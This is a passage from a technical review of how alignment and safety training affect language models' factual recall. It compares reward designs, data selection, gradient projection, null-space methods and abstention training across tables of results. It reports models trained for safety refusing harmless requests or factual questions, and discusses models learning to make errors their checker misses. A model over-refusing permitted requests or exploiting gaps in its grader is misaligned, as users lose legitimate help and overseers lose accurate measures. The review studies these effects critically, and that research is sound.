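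The researchers first fine-tuned a model on the most accurate of its own answers to about 3,000 prompts, then trained it with GRPO on 4,000 more. Across the six test sets, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 points on average, the number of correct facts rose by 23%, and a language model judged the answers at least as helpful as the starting model's. With these average changes, a model that began with 50 correct and 50 false claims would end up with about 62 correct and 23 false. The model therefore didn't become more accurate by being vaguer. But the reward included a comparison with the starting model's answers, so training directly optimised something close to the helpfulness measure.

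### One error and the answer fails

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler, all-or-nothing reward. An answer scored 1 if a language model found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 if it found any. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that had already been fully post-trained.

A reward that can only be 0 or 1 might protect other abilities because, in the ideal-case formula for preference optimisation, training multiplies the probabilities of all passing answers by the same factor, so they don't change relative to one another. A graded reward also reorders the acceptable answers and may favour whatever style the checker tends to score highly.

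However, a binary reward has its own bias towards short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims passes about 60% of the time, one with 50 claims passes only about 8%, and one with no claims always passes. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

In practice, the answers kept most of their content. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the number of correct claims in long answers stayed nearly the same while the number of false ones dropped substantially. They compared the binary reward on the 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and with a graded reward based on VeriScore, a method that extracts claims from an answer and checks each one:

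| Training | False claims in long answers | Change in AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.2% | – |
| DPO on the more factual answers | 66.9% | not given here |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | −22.8% |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | −1.4% |

The paper also gives a lower starting rate for long answers, 61.9%, so these figures probably come from only one of its two long-answer tests.

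The large loss under the VeriScore reward doesn't refute Meta's method. That method also relies on VeriScore, but it adds terms for detail and relevance, which Meta's own experiments showed such a reward needs. The comparison appears to leave those terms out. The loss under the binary reward was small partly because the team stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%.

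On short questions, where the 8-billion-parameter model could answer "I don't know", its rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy stayed about the same. It had learned when to hold back an answer and seems to have lost little of what it knew.

Other teams have chosen different compromises. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a reward for the final answer, arguing that rewarding the outcome alone gives too little feedback and makes training unstable. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual checklist with a score from an ordinary preference model and a penalty for excessive length. This penalty is compatible with Meta's reward for detail, since an answer can contain more correct facts in fewer words.

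### Adding a fact checker to fine-tuning

The methods above mostly train for accuracy in a separate round. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues, 2026) instead builds an accuracy check into SFT. Its method, AWARE, is for developers who want to adapt an existing model to new data without making it less truthful.

For each training instruction, the model writes four answers and a second model, by default Google's Gemma 12B, scores each from 0 to 1. The mean μ and the spread σ of the scores then set a weight β between two lessons:

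update = (1 − β) × (towards the example answer) + λβ × (towards the better-scoring of the model's own answers)

β = (1 − γe^(−σ)) × (1 − μ^ρ), limited to values from 0 to 1

AWARE is meant to have a model imitate the example when its answers are already good, and learn more from the checker when they are poor or inconsistent. If all four answers score badly, AWARE sets β to 0 and replaces the example with an abstention such as "I do not know".

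The published formula can't work as intended with the published settings, γ = 3 and ρ = 2. Scores between 0 and 1 never have a spread σ above 0.5, so 3e^(−σ) is always at least 1.8 and the first bracket is always negative. β would then be 0 for every instruction, and AWARE would be ordinary SFT with some answers replaced by abstentions. The paper's plots show β above 0, so the code presumably uses a different formula. The results are evidence for AWARE as a whole more than for this way of balancing the two lessons.

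Bhatt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the Alpaca instructions and tested its truthfulness on difficult questions that need long answers. The table gives percentages of those questions, except in the last column, which is a GPT-based score for answers to the Alpaca task. TruthRL is a reinforcement learning method that penalises wrong answers but not expressions of uncertainty.

| Training | Truthful | False | Declined | Task score |
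|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.4 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 64.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 75.8 |
| TruthRL | 48.7 | 14.1 | 37.2 | 75.4 |
| AWARE | 50.3 | 12.5 | 37.2 | 76.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model decline to answer less often, and most of the extra answers were false. AWARE more than halved the false answers without declining more often than the starting model, and it did slightly better on the task than ordinary fine-tuning. Its lead over TruthRL is under two points, and Bhatt and colleagues give no margin of error. They also don't report answer length here, so the truthful answers could have become vaguer.

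Bhatt and colleagues describe the test questions as beyond the model's knowledge, so a well-aligned model should avoid inventing answers. Yet by their own measure, AWARE answers half of the questions truthfully. Either many of them are within the model's knowledge or the judge is too generous.

AWARE's threshold for abstaining also needs to be set carefully. In a separate safety experiment on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, a higher threshold reduced harmful responses from 33.7% to 5.8%, but it also reduced the task score from 75.2 to 52.1 because the model began to refuse harmless requests.

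### Choosing which preferences to learn from

A developer could also keep the training method and discard the preference pairs that do the most damage. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, rank pairs by three features that they can compute cheaply before training. The most informative is the starting model's own preference:

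m = (log probability of preferred answer ÷ its length) − (log probability of rejected answer ÷ its length)

If m is large and positive, the model already favours the preferred answer and has little to learn from the pair. If m is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong existing preference, which takes a large change to the weights. BALIGN therefore favours pairs with m near zero. It also favours pairs whose two answers are similar in length, because a large difference in length can dominate what DPO learns. Finally, it favours pairs whose vocabulary differs from that of the general tasks the developer wants to protect.

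To test each feature, Kim and colleagues divided a set of human preferences into five equal parts by risk and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each part separately. When they sorted by m, the average score on five general tests fell by 0.08 points after training on the safest part and by 3.48 after training on the riskiest. When they sorted by length difference, it fell by 0.38 and 2.19 points. Vocabulary made little difference to forgetting, but the pairs most similar to general tasks taught the model less about the preferences.

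The main experiment combined the three features and kept only 5% of the pairs. These are the results, in points, for preferences about harmlessness:

| Pairs used | Llama 3.1 8B: general ability lost | Llama 3.1 8B: alignment gained | Qwen2.5 7B: general ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

On Llama, training on a random 5% of the data protected factuality almost as well as training on a careful selection, so nearly all the protection came from using less data. The careful selection did produce a stronger alignment effect. On Qwen, it reduced the factuality loss further than the random subset did. "Alignment gained" is the increase in the share of unseen pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability, so it is a poor measure of the quality of the answers the model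 writes.

The study also doesn't show whether BALIGN preserves factual accuracy. Its five tests cover multiple-choice knowledge, science questions, instruction following, code and mathematics, and none measures hallucination. MMLU, one of the five, can miss a large loss of recall, as it did for the Llama model that Sun and colleagues trained for safety. BALIGN is a promising way to reduce forgetting in general, but it still needs to be tested on factual recall.

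### Does the choice of alignment method matter?

If some standard methods damage factuality less than others, developers might get part of the benefit without building a fact checker. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on LLaMA-7B. Besides SFT and DPO, they tested KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad; ORPO, which combines SFT and preference optimisation in one step; and best-of-16 sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer in a given respect.

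| Method | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, harder instructions | Conciseness, AlpacaEval | Safety, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.0% | 75.8% | 53.4% | 60.3% |
| Best of 16 | 64.0% | 79.5% | 46.3% | 63.4% |
| DPO | 63.4% | 82.7% | 31.7% | 90.5% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 83.9% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| ORPO | 64.2% | 77.1% | 53.0% | 73.1% |

These scores come from sampling with little randomness. Janiak and colleagues also tested PPO, but one of their tables gives it a factuality score of 58.9% on AlpacaEval, while another implies 65.7%.

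DPO and KTO score higher than SFT on factuality in Janiak and colleagues' study, whereas DPO lowered the precision of biographies in *FLAME*. At least part of the difference comes from how factuality is defined. Janiak and colleagues include completeness, so a longer answer can gain points for its extra correct facts, and their DPO and KTO models were the least concise. On summaries, where a separate classifier looked for claims that the source text doesn't support, all the methods scored between 82% and 84%.

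Janiak and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with the judge on factuality 77.6% of the time, so gaps of two or three points on AlpacaEval don't reliably distinguish the methods. The safety differences are much larger. DPO raised safety by 30 points over SFT without lowering this broad measure of factuality, which is evidence against the idea that safer training always makes answers worse. But there is no score for the pretrained model, and the measure can't show whether the DPO model made more false claims in its longer answers.

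### Starting models and graders

The main results from the methods that train for accuracy or select data rest on different comparisons:

| Method | Starting model | Compared with a pretrained model? | Checker during training | Grader of factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | pretrained Llama-2 70B | yes, on biographies | retrieval-based check of each claim | FActScore, which works in a similar way |
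| Meta's three-part reward | the paper's "base model", aligned or not | not necessarily | a faster version of VeriScore | the original VeriScore |
| Binary reward | fully post-trained Qwen3 | no | Qwen3-32B, looking for contradictions | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, looking for support |
| AWARE | instruction-trained Llama 3.2 | no | language model that scores faithfulness | a similar language-model check |
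| BALIGN | instruction-trained Llama and Qwen | no | none | none |

FLAME is the only one of these papers that clearly measures how much factuality is lost after pretraining, and its method recovers about half of that loss. The other methods improve models that alignment may already have made less factual. Without the pretrained model's score on the same questions, we can't tell whether a 23-point drop in hallucination is larger or smaller than the increase alignment caused.

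The choice of grader matters because a model can learn during training to make errors that its checker misses. If the grader misses the same errors, the score won't reflect them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues deliberately graded with the original VeriScore rather than the version used in training, but they call this only "partial evidence" that the model hadn't overfitted to one judge. Both versions still extract claims and search the web for support in much the same way.

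The checker used to train the model with the binary reward accepted any claim that the retrieved pages didn't contradict, so the model could have learned to state falsehoods too obscure for those pages to mention. The GPT-4.1 graders counted a claim as correct only if they found support for it, so they would have marked many such falsehoods as errors. The hallucination rate fell by their measure too, which makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned to exploit gaps in its checker.

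## Can limiting changes to the model preserve its knowledge?

In one study of safety training, limiting how training changed the models preserved their scores on short factual questions. Sun and colleagues trained two models to refuse harmful requests, and a small adjustment to each training step kept most or all of the correct answers that ordinary training lost. But both models answered fewer than one in 25 questions correctly before this training, and nobody has shown whether ordinary training erased the knowledge or made the models refuse to answer. Most researchers who propose such methods test factual knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, or not at all.

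The methods below restrict how training can change the model's predictions on old text, its weights, its internal activations or its outputs, rather than improving the data or rewards it learns from.

### Replay, weight averaging and low-rank updates

*Replay* means continuing to train on old material while teaching something new. Ouyang and colleagues did this in 2022 when they mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning, a method they called PPO-ptx. If J is the usual RLHF objective, PPO-ptx maximises

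J + γ × (average log probability of pretraining text)

where γ sets how much the old text counts. What replay tries to hold fixed is the model's ability to predict that text. An update that makes a sentence about an actress's birthplace less probable lowers the second term, but only if the sentence is in the sample. Any sample is tiny compared with the full pretraining text, so most facts are safe only if protection spreads from the sampled sentences to the rest. None of the tests on which PPO-ptx reduced the losses shows whether it protects recall.

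*Weight averaging* leaves training alone and partly undoes it afterwards. If θ₀ is the set of weights before alignment and θ₁ the set after, the developer uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

with α between 0 and 1. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Yong Lin and colleagues found that this simple blend gave a better balance between alignment and forgetting than the competing methods they tried, and that using a different α for different layers improved it further. They measured forgetting with reading comprehension, commonsense questions and translation, so again not with recall.

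*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them. For a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and columns, the model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers mainly use LoRA to save memory, but some also expect it to reduce forgetting because it leaves less room for change. However, LoRA limits only how many directions the correction can have in each matrix, not how large the correction becomes or whether those directions matter for facts.

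### Removing the part of an update that affects other abilities

Projection does steer it away. Let *g* be the gradient of the safety loss, which is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training takes a small step of −η*g*, where η is the learning rate. Let *c* be the gradient of the loss on some general task that the developer wants to protect. For a small change in the weights Δθ, the loss on that task changes by approximately

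⟨*c*, Δθ⟩

which is zero when Δθ is at right angles to *c*. So the developer needs the part of *g* that is at right angles to *c*. If *u* is *c* rescaled to length 1, the part of *g* along *c* is *u*(*u*ᵀ*g*), and subtracting it leaves the part that is safe to use. With several tasks, let the columns of *U* be unit vectors, at right angles to one another, that together span all the tasks' gradients. The general rule is

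*g̃* = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*)

Multiplying both sides by *U*ᵀ gives *U*ᵀ*g̃* = *U*ᵀ*g* − *U*ᵀ*g* = 0, because *U*ᵀ*U* is the identity matrix. The new step therefore has no component along any protected direction.

Imagine a model with only two weights, whose general task has the gradient (1, 0):

| Safety gradient *g* | General-task loss after an ordinary step | Projected gradient *g̃* |
|---|---|---|
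| (3, 4) | falls by 3η | (0, 4) |
| (−3, 4) | rises by 3η | (0, 4) |
| (3, 0) | falls by 3η | (0, 0) |
| (−3, 0) | rises by 3η | (0, 0) |

Projection slows safety training. In the first two rows, an ordinary step lowers the safety loss by about 25η and a projected one by 16η. In the last two rows, projection leaves no safety gradient to learn from. Like Young's tax rate, projection does not account for whether safety and the general task agree. With a safety gradient of (3, 0), ordinary training would have improved both, but projection prevents this by removing the whole gradient.

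Sun and colleagues call their version Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA). They use 200 helpful answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses, and 200 correct answers from HaluEval, a dataset for studying hallucination. Each set yields one gradient, so *U* has only two columns, each with seven or eight billion entries. The gradients change as the weights do, so the method recalculates them every 30 steps during SFT and every five during DPO.

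They prove that the projected step lowers the safety loss faster than any other step of the same length that leaves the reference losses unchanged. The proof holds only for very small steps. Real training steps are larger, and their small side effects can accumulate over a run. The proof also applies only to the losses on the chosen examples, so it does not cover facts unrelated to the 400 examples.

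### How much of SimpleQA the method preserved

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT and then DPO on 10,000 safety examples. Sun and colleagues also tested the three older protections. For replay, they mixed in 10,000 UltraFeedback examples instead of pretraining text. IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions, such as those about format. Higher scores are better in every column.

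| Training | Qwen: SimpleQA | Qwen: StrongREJECT | Llama: SimpleQA | Llama: StrongREJECT | Llama: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.33 | 44.83 | 1.90 | 56.59 | 67.28 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.53 | 95.53 | 0.28 | 99.87 | 43.25 |
| With weight averaging | 1.62 | 73.44 | 1.04 | 83.29 | 62.11 |
| With LoRA | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.07 | 99.93 | 16.82 |
| With replay | 3.49 | 73.16 | 4.05 | 75.73 | 59.15 |
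| With OGPSA | 3.03 | 97.14 | 3.28 | 94.48 | 57.67 |

On Qwen, projection kept nearly all of the starting SimpleQA score and left the model slightly more resistant to harmful requests than ordinary training did. On Llama, the SimpleQA score ended well above its starting value, but the model was somewhat less safe. Besides losing five points on StrongREJECT, it refused 45.8% of toxic requests from real users, compared with 59.4% after ordinary training.

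Replay restored SimpleQA performance at least as well as projection, but it reduced safety much more. It also took longer. For SFT, ordinary training took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection 2 hours 56 minutes and replay 4 hours 5 minutes. Replay might have balanced factuality and safety better with a smaller share of general data, since the mixture contained as many general examples as safety ones.

Weight averaging produced scores close to halfway between those of the starting model and the trained one on both measures. For Llama, the halfway points are 1.09 on SimpleQA and 78.2 on StrongREJECT, and the averaged model scored 1.04 and 83.3. Averaging therefore restored some recall mostly by giving up some of the safety gained in training.

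LoRA produced the safest models in the table, but they scored worst on every other measure shown. The comparison puts LoRA at a disadvantage because its learning rate, following the usual practice, was 100 times that of the other methods. Still, it shows that restricting rank alone doesn't preserve recall.

### Reasons for caution about the result

If Sun and colleagues used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, Qwen answered about 144 correctly before training, 23 after ordinary training, and 131 after training with projection. Chance variation in the choice of questions would move a score near 3% by about half a point either way. The differences between ordinary training and the other two results are too large to come from this variation alone, but the gap between 3.33% and 3.03% may be due to chance. The paper reports no error bars, however, and a second training run could change the scores by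 more than a different choice of questions would.

The experiment also does not show what happens to the much larger number of facts that these models can state. A test of easier facts, with a starting score of 40% or 50%, would better show how much ordinary knowledge safety training puts at risk.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only slightly. Qwen fell from 73.50 to 72.14 after ordinary training and to 70.64 with projection. Llama fell from 71.07 to 69.00 after ordinary training and to 70.00 with projection. On this evidence, projection protected the ability to produce an answer much more than the ability to choose one from a list, which ordinary training had barely reduced.

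Even with the projected update, Llama's instruction following also stayed nearly ten points below its starting value, although helpfulness was one of the two protected directions.

Projection also raises the headline figure, an average gain over ten benchmarks, from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. The published numbers match a simple average of the percentage change on each benchmark, so a test with a very low starting score has a very large influence. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points that projection added on Qwen. On Llama it contributes 15.8 points, more than the whole improvement of 13.2, so the other nine benchmarks together got slightly worse. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

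Meta had already aligned the starting Llama model, so a method that restores its starting score hasn't recovered any factuality the model may have lost during that earlier alignment.

### Forgotten answers or refused ones?

Sun and colleagues don't separate wrong SimpleQA answers from questions the model didn't attempt, in either their main results or their appendix. The correct answers the model lost could have become false statements, admissions of ignorance or safety refusals.

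Refusals are a likely cause of the low scores, because every preferred answer in the 10,000 safety examples was a refusal written by GPT-4o mini. The examples included no case in which answering was right. None of the ten benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless requests after this training. The LoRA version of Llama scored 10.3% on GPQA, where random guessing would score about 25%. Wrong choices alone could hardly produce a score that low, so the model must often have failed to choose an option, either by refusing or by answering in a form the grader couldn't read.

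Projection also raised Llama's SimpleQA score from 1.90% to 3.28%. OGPSA uses its reference examples only to calculate directions to avoid and never trains on them, so the extra correct answers must have come from knowledge that the starting model had but didn't express.

The choice of reference examples points the same way. These are the results when the team protected different directions during SFT on Qwen:

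| Reference examples | SimpleQA | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SFT) | 0.79 | 90.48 |
| Helpful answers | 1.16 | 91.60 |
| Correct answers from HaluEval | 3.70 | 86.09 |
| Both, as two directions | 3.61 | 87.43 |
| School mathematics problems | 3.44 | 91.23 |

Protecting mathematics problems preserved SimpleQA performance almost as well as protecting factual answers did, even though mathematics problems don't contain facts such as who won an engineering award in 2010. Training may therefore have damaged the model's general readiness to give a definite answer. The high MMLU scores cast doubt on this, since a model that had simply learned to refuse questions should have refused some of those multiple-choice questions too. The model might refuse only questions without listed options, or the facts might have become harder to retrieve without a list. Counting the responses that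 the grader marked "not attempted" would settle much of this, and probing the stored facts could help with the rest.

The method depends on keeping its directions up to date. When the team calculated them only once, SimpleQA fell to 1.02% after SFT and 1.50% after DPO, close to the scores without projection. The number of examples mattered much less, as 50 of each kind worked about as well as 200. Projection also helped in smaller Qwen models. With 3 billion parameters, it raised the SimpleQA score after SFT from 0.37% to 1.13%.

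### Protecting a layer's outputs

A *null-space* method protects what each layer computes, where OGPSA protects the loss on chosen examples. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by the matrix *W*. Run some general text through the model, collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix *K*, and call the outputs *V* = *WK*. If safety training adds a change Δ with Δ*K* = 0, then

(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK* + Δ*K* = *V*

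so the layer treats those inputs exactly as before, however large Δ is. Unlike the argument for OGPSA, this doesn't depend on small steps. But it covers only inputs that are combinations of the collected ones. If every collected input is a multiple of (1, 0), the change Δ = (0, 5) has no effect on any of them, but it shifts the output for the input (0.6, 0.8) by 4.

Niu and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning. They collect inputs from 1,000 examples of common-sense instructions, mathematics and code, find the directions in which those inputs are nearly zero, and confine every update to those directions. Their claimed proof that the model keeps its abilities relies on the equation above. Under their second theorem, the projected step never makes the safety objective worse if the learning rate is suitable, but this is a weak guarantee because a step of zero would also satisfy it.

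In the experiments, the share of HarmBench attacks that drew a harmful answer fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. MMLU scores changed by less than 0.2 points for either model, and scores on SuperGPQA, a harder multiple-choice test, fell by at most 0.7 points. But neither test requires free recall. MMLU scores barely changed when Sun and colleagues found a loss on SimpleQA, so a steady MMLU score can't rule out a similar loss here.

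One result weakly suggests that protecting inputs might not be enough. Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with gradient projection memory, a 2021 method that also protects directions found in a layer's inputs. After SFT, Qwen scored 1.06% on SimpleQA with gradient projection memory, compared with 0.79% with ordinary training and 3.61% with OGPSA. Niu's team used a different method and different data, so someone would have to run SimpleQA on their models to find out whether the result applies to them.

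Protecting more inputs also limits what a model can learn. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved but safety declined, because the added examples left fewer directions free for updates. A layer has only a few thousand dimensions. If the collected inputs spanned all of them, every update would be reduced to zero, as the safety gradient (3, 0) was. This method therefore probably cannot protect every fact a model knows, and a developer has to hope that a modest sample represents the rest. The same algebra can also protect features that support refusals while a model trains on something else.

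*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies a null-space projection while the model writes. A small trained network estimates how acceptable the answer will be, and the method shifts the model's activations in the direction that raises this estimate, after removing any part of the shift that lies along directions common in harmless prompts.

Keeping the nudge at right angles to the activation gives less protection than the method's name suggests. At the last layer, the scores for possible next tokens are *W*(*o* + *Pu*) = *Wo* + *WPu*, where *o* is the activation and *Pu* the projected nudge. Even when *Pu* is at right angles to *o*, *WPu* can be nonzero and change the scores. For example, suppose *o* is (1, 0), the nudge is (0, 4), and the scores of two tokens are the first and second coordinates. The nudge changes their scores from 1 and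 0 to 1 and 4, so the model picks the second token instead of the first. Whether harmless answers stay the same therefore depends on the trained network producing only small nudges on harmless prompts. Dang and colleagues claim that their method maintains "factual utility", but their list of contributions defines core performance as coherence and diversity, which a false answer can also have.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less than imitation

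Training with reinforcement learning instead of imitation may limit changes to the model without any added constraint. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained models with either SFT or reinforcement learning, using dozens of settings for each, and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on older tasks hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell substantially after SFT, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

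To find out why, the team built a toy version small enough to train to completion. They trained a simple network to label images of digits and clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. Many ways of answering were therefore fully correct, and the team could see which one each method produced.

Suppose that, for one even digit, the starting network gives the correct labels 2 and 4 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and the incorrect label 7 the remaining 0.4. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and strengthens the correct ones. If it removes 7 and keeps the ratio of 2 to 4, their probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17, and the KL divergence from the starting network is log(1 ÷ 0.6), or 0.51. If the SFT examples all happen to use the label 4, a network that imitates them perfectly has a divergence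 of log(1 ÷ 0.1), or 2.30. Both networks are always right, but the second has moved much further from the starting network. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct solution closest to the starting model.

That distance predicted forgetting well. In the toy experiment, the KL divergence between the starting and trained networks on the *new* task explained 96% of the variation in how much the trained networks forgot about clothing. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. This is one reason not to expect much from a method like LoRA, which restricts the form of the weight change but not how much the outputs change.

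Two further tests suggest that the model forgets less because it trains on answers it already tends to give, not because of reinforcement learning itself. SFT on labels calculated to be as close as possible to the starting network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On the chemistry questions, a version of reinforcement learning that only imitated the model's own correct answers, without pushing it away from wrong ones, did about as well as the full method.

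The answers may also need to come from the model as it changes during training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested a form of SFT on answers written by the starting model. For a similar gain on the new task, it still caused a significantly larger drop on other tasks than reinforcement learning, which samples new answers as the model changes. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but then the model couldn't reach the same performance on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Self-generated data of the kind *FLAME* uses might therefore give only part of the benefit of sampling new answers throughout training.

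Preserving knowledge is harder in safety training than in training on mathematics or chemistry. Reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the original model if there is one, but a model that readily answers harmful requests has to change a great deal before it refuses them all. When Niu and colleagues trained for safety with ordinary reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, general abilities dropped significantly. Adding the penalty prevented most of that drop but also undid much of the safety gain. The finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting therefore doesn't necessarily extend to training models to refuse.

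We also don't know whether this finding carries over to recall. The older tasks in Shenfeld and colleagues' study included MMLU and TruthfulQA but no short factual questions without answer options. They say they can't explain how a large shift on a new task disrupts old knowledge, and that they haven't tested the largest models.

### Leaving the weights alone

The most cautious approach is not to train the model at all. URIAL, a method from 2023, aligns a base model with a prompt that contains a short description of a good assistant and three fixed example conversations. In the same study, base and aligned models usually ranked the same next token first, and most of the differences involved style, such as greetings, transitions and safety disclaimers. If alignment mainly teaches style, a prompt might be able to supply that style instead.

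Prompting can't erase stored facts, but it can change which facts the model states and how much it writes. GPT-4 rated the factuality of URIAL's answers, along with their helpfulness, clarity, depth and safety. Those ratings measure how accurate GPT-4 judged the answers to be, not how many facts the prompted model could recall. *FLAME* offers better evidence for prompting in general, since its prompted base model was more precise than any of the trained versions, though it stated fewer correct facts. A prompted base model also has a practical weakness, because a user can add text that works against the prompt.

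*Proxy-tuning* (2024) trains a small model and borrows the effect. A developer takes a small base model, aligns it, and measures how alignment changed its next-token probabilities. The large model, which stays untrained, then makes the same adjustment at every token:

P(*y*) ∝ P_large(*y*) × P_small,aligned(*y*) ÷ P_small,base(*y*)

This formula has the same form as the ideal result of preference optimisation, with the ratio of the two small models' probabilities in place of exp(r/β). If alignment doubles the small model's probability of beginning with a polite phrase, the large model's probability for that phrase also doubles before rescaling.

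On a factual token, the ratio of the small model's probability after alignment to its probability before should ideally be the same for every candidate, which preserves the large model's ranking. But alignment may have shifted the small model toward a wrong answer. Suppose the large model gives the right town a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, and alignment moved the small model from 0.5 on each to 0.25 on the right town and 0.75 on the wrong one. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the right town and 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 for the wrong one. After normalization, the right town's probability falls to one third, so the combined output favors the wrong town even though the large model's knowledge is unchanged.

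Proxy-tuning did better in its original experiments than this example might suggest. Llama 2 models guided by a 7-billion-parameter chat model were more truthful on TruthfulQA than versions whose weights Meta had aligned directly. Its developers thought this might be because the method retains factual knowledge better. Higher TruthfulQA scores don't confirm this, because a model can also raise its score by becoming more guarded. The developers also tested the method on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, but they used a small model trained specifically to answer such questions, so the results don't show how alignment affects recall.

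### Alignment data in pretraining

A developer can also start alignment earlier, while the model is still learning its facts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without invented documents in which AI systems decline a tempting harmful option. When included, these documents made up about 1% of the training text. In two-choice scenarios of the same kind, the base model trained without the documents chose the harmful option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with them. After both models went through the same SFT and DPO, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

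This approach holds nothing fixed. It relies on ordinary pretraining text, still about 99% of the total, to keep teaching facts alongside the new documents. Among the methods in this section it has one of the more direct tests of recall, PopQA, which asks short questions about people, places and works without listing any options. Tice and colleagues tested models that received the documents throughout training, only in the last tenth, or in a short extra stage at the end. All scores come after SFT and DPO:

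| Extra documents | PopQA | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Throughout training | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Last tenth only | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Short stage at the end | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Recall changed by at most one percentage point, but it started at only 11%, so rounding could hide a fairly large relative loss. Two of the three versions lost six points on MMLU, though Tice and colleagues describe the scores as largely consistent. They had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

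The result concerns a different kind of alignment from the one that lowered SimpleQA scores. The invented documents train a model to choose well when it could deceive people or seek power, and the scenarios don't measure whether it refuses a user's harmful request. Developers would still need later training to teach refusal. Every model in the table went through the same SFT and DPO, so the scores show how much the extra documents reduced performance, but not how much recall those two stages removed.

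## Does declining to answer preserve factuality or reduce it?

Declining to answer usually does both. A model that abstains gives fewer false answers, but it also withholds some correct ones. How many it withholds depends on how well it picks the questions to decline. In the studies below, the share of correct answers lost ranges from none to well over half.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

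To teach a model to abstain, a developer first has to find out which questions it can't answer. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) describe an early version of the usual method in *R-Tuning*. They asked a pretrained model every question in a training set, then put the questions it answered correctly into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set. They then fine-tuned the model on both.

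The simplest variant replaces the answer to each uncertain question with an expression such as "I don't know". R-Tuning's main version keeps the correct answer and adds a statement of confidence. After answering, the model is asked in a fixed prompt whether it is sure, and it continues with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A developer can decide which of the unsure answers to withhold. But this version also trains the model on facts it lacked, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful over many passes through the data. R-Tuning makes only one pass, which should limit the damage.

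Zhang, Diao and colleagues evaluated R-Tuning by ranking each model's answers by confidence and averaging the precision down the list, so a model scores well if its confident answers are the correct ones. With LLaMA-13B on MMLU, R-Tuning scored 68.9 and ordinary fine-tuning 51.9. With LLaMA-7B on unfamiliar subjects from another dataset, R-Tuning did slightly worse, at 74.6 against 78.1. The main accuracy figures count only the questions the model answered, so they don't show how many of the questions it declined it would have answered correctly.

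### Why trained models decline questions they could answer

Cheng and colleagues measured that loss in 2024, using the variant that replaces answers with "I don't know". Accuracy fell by more than a third on both tests, from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

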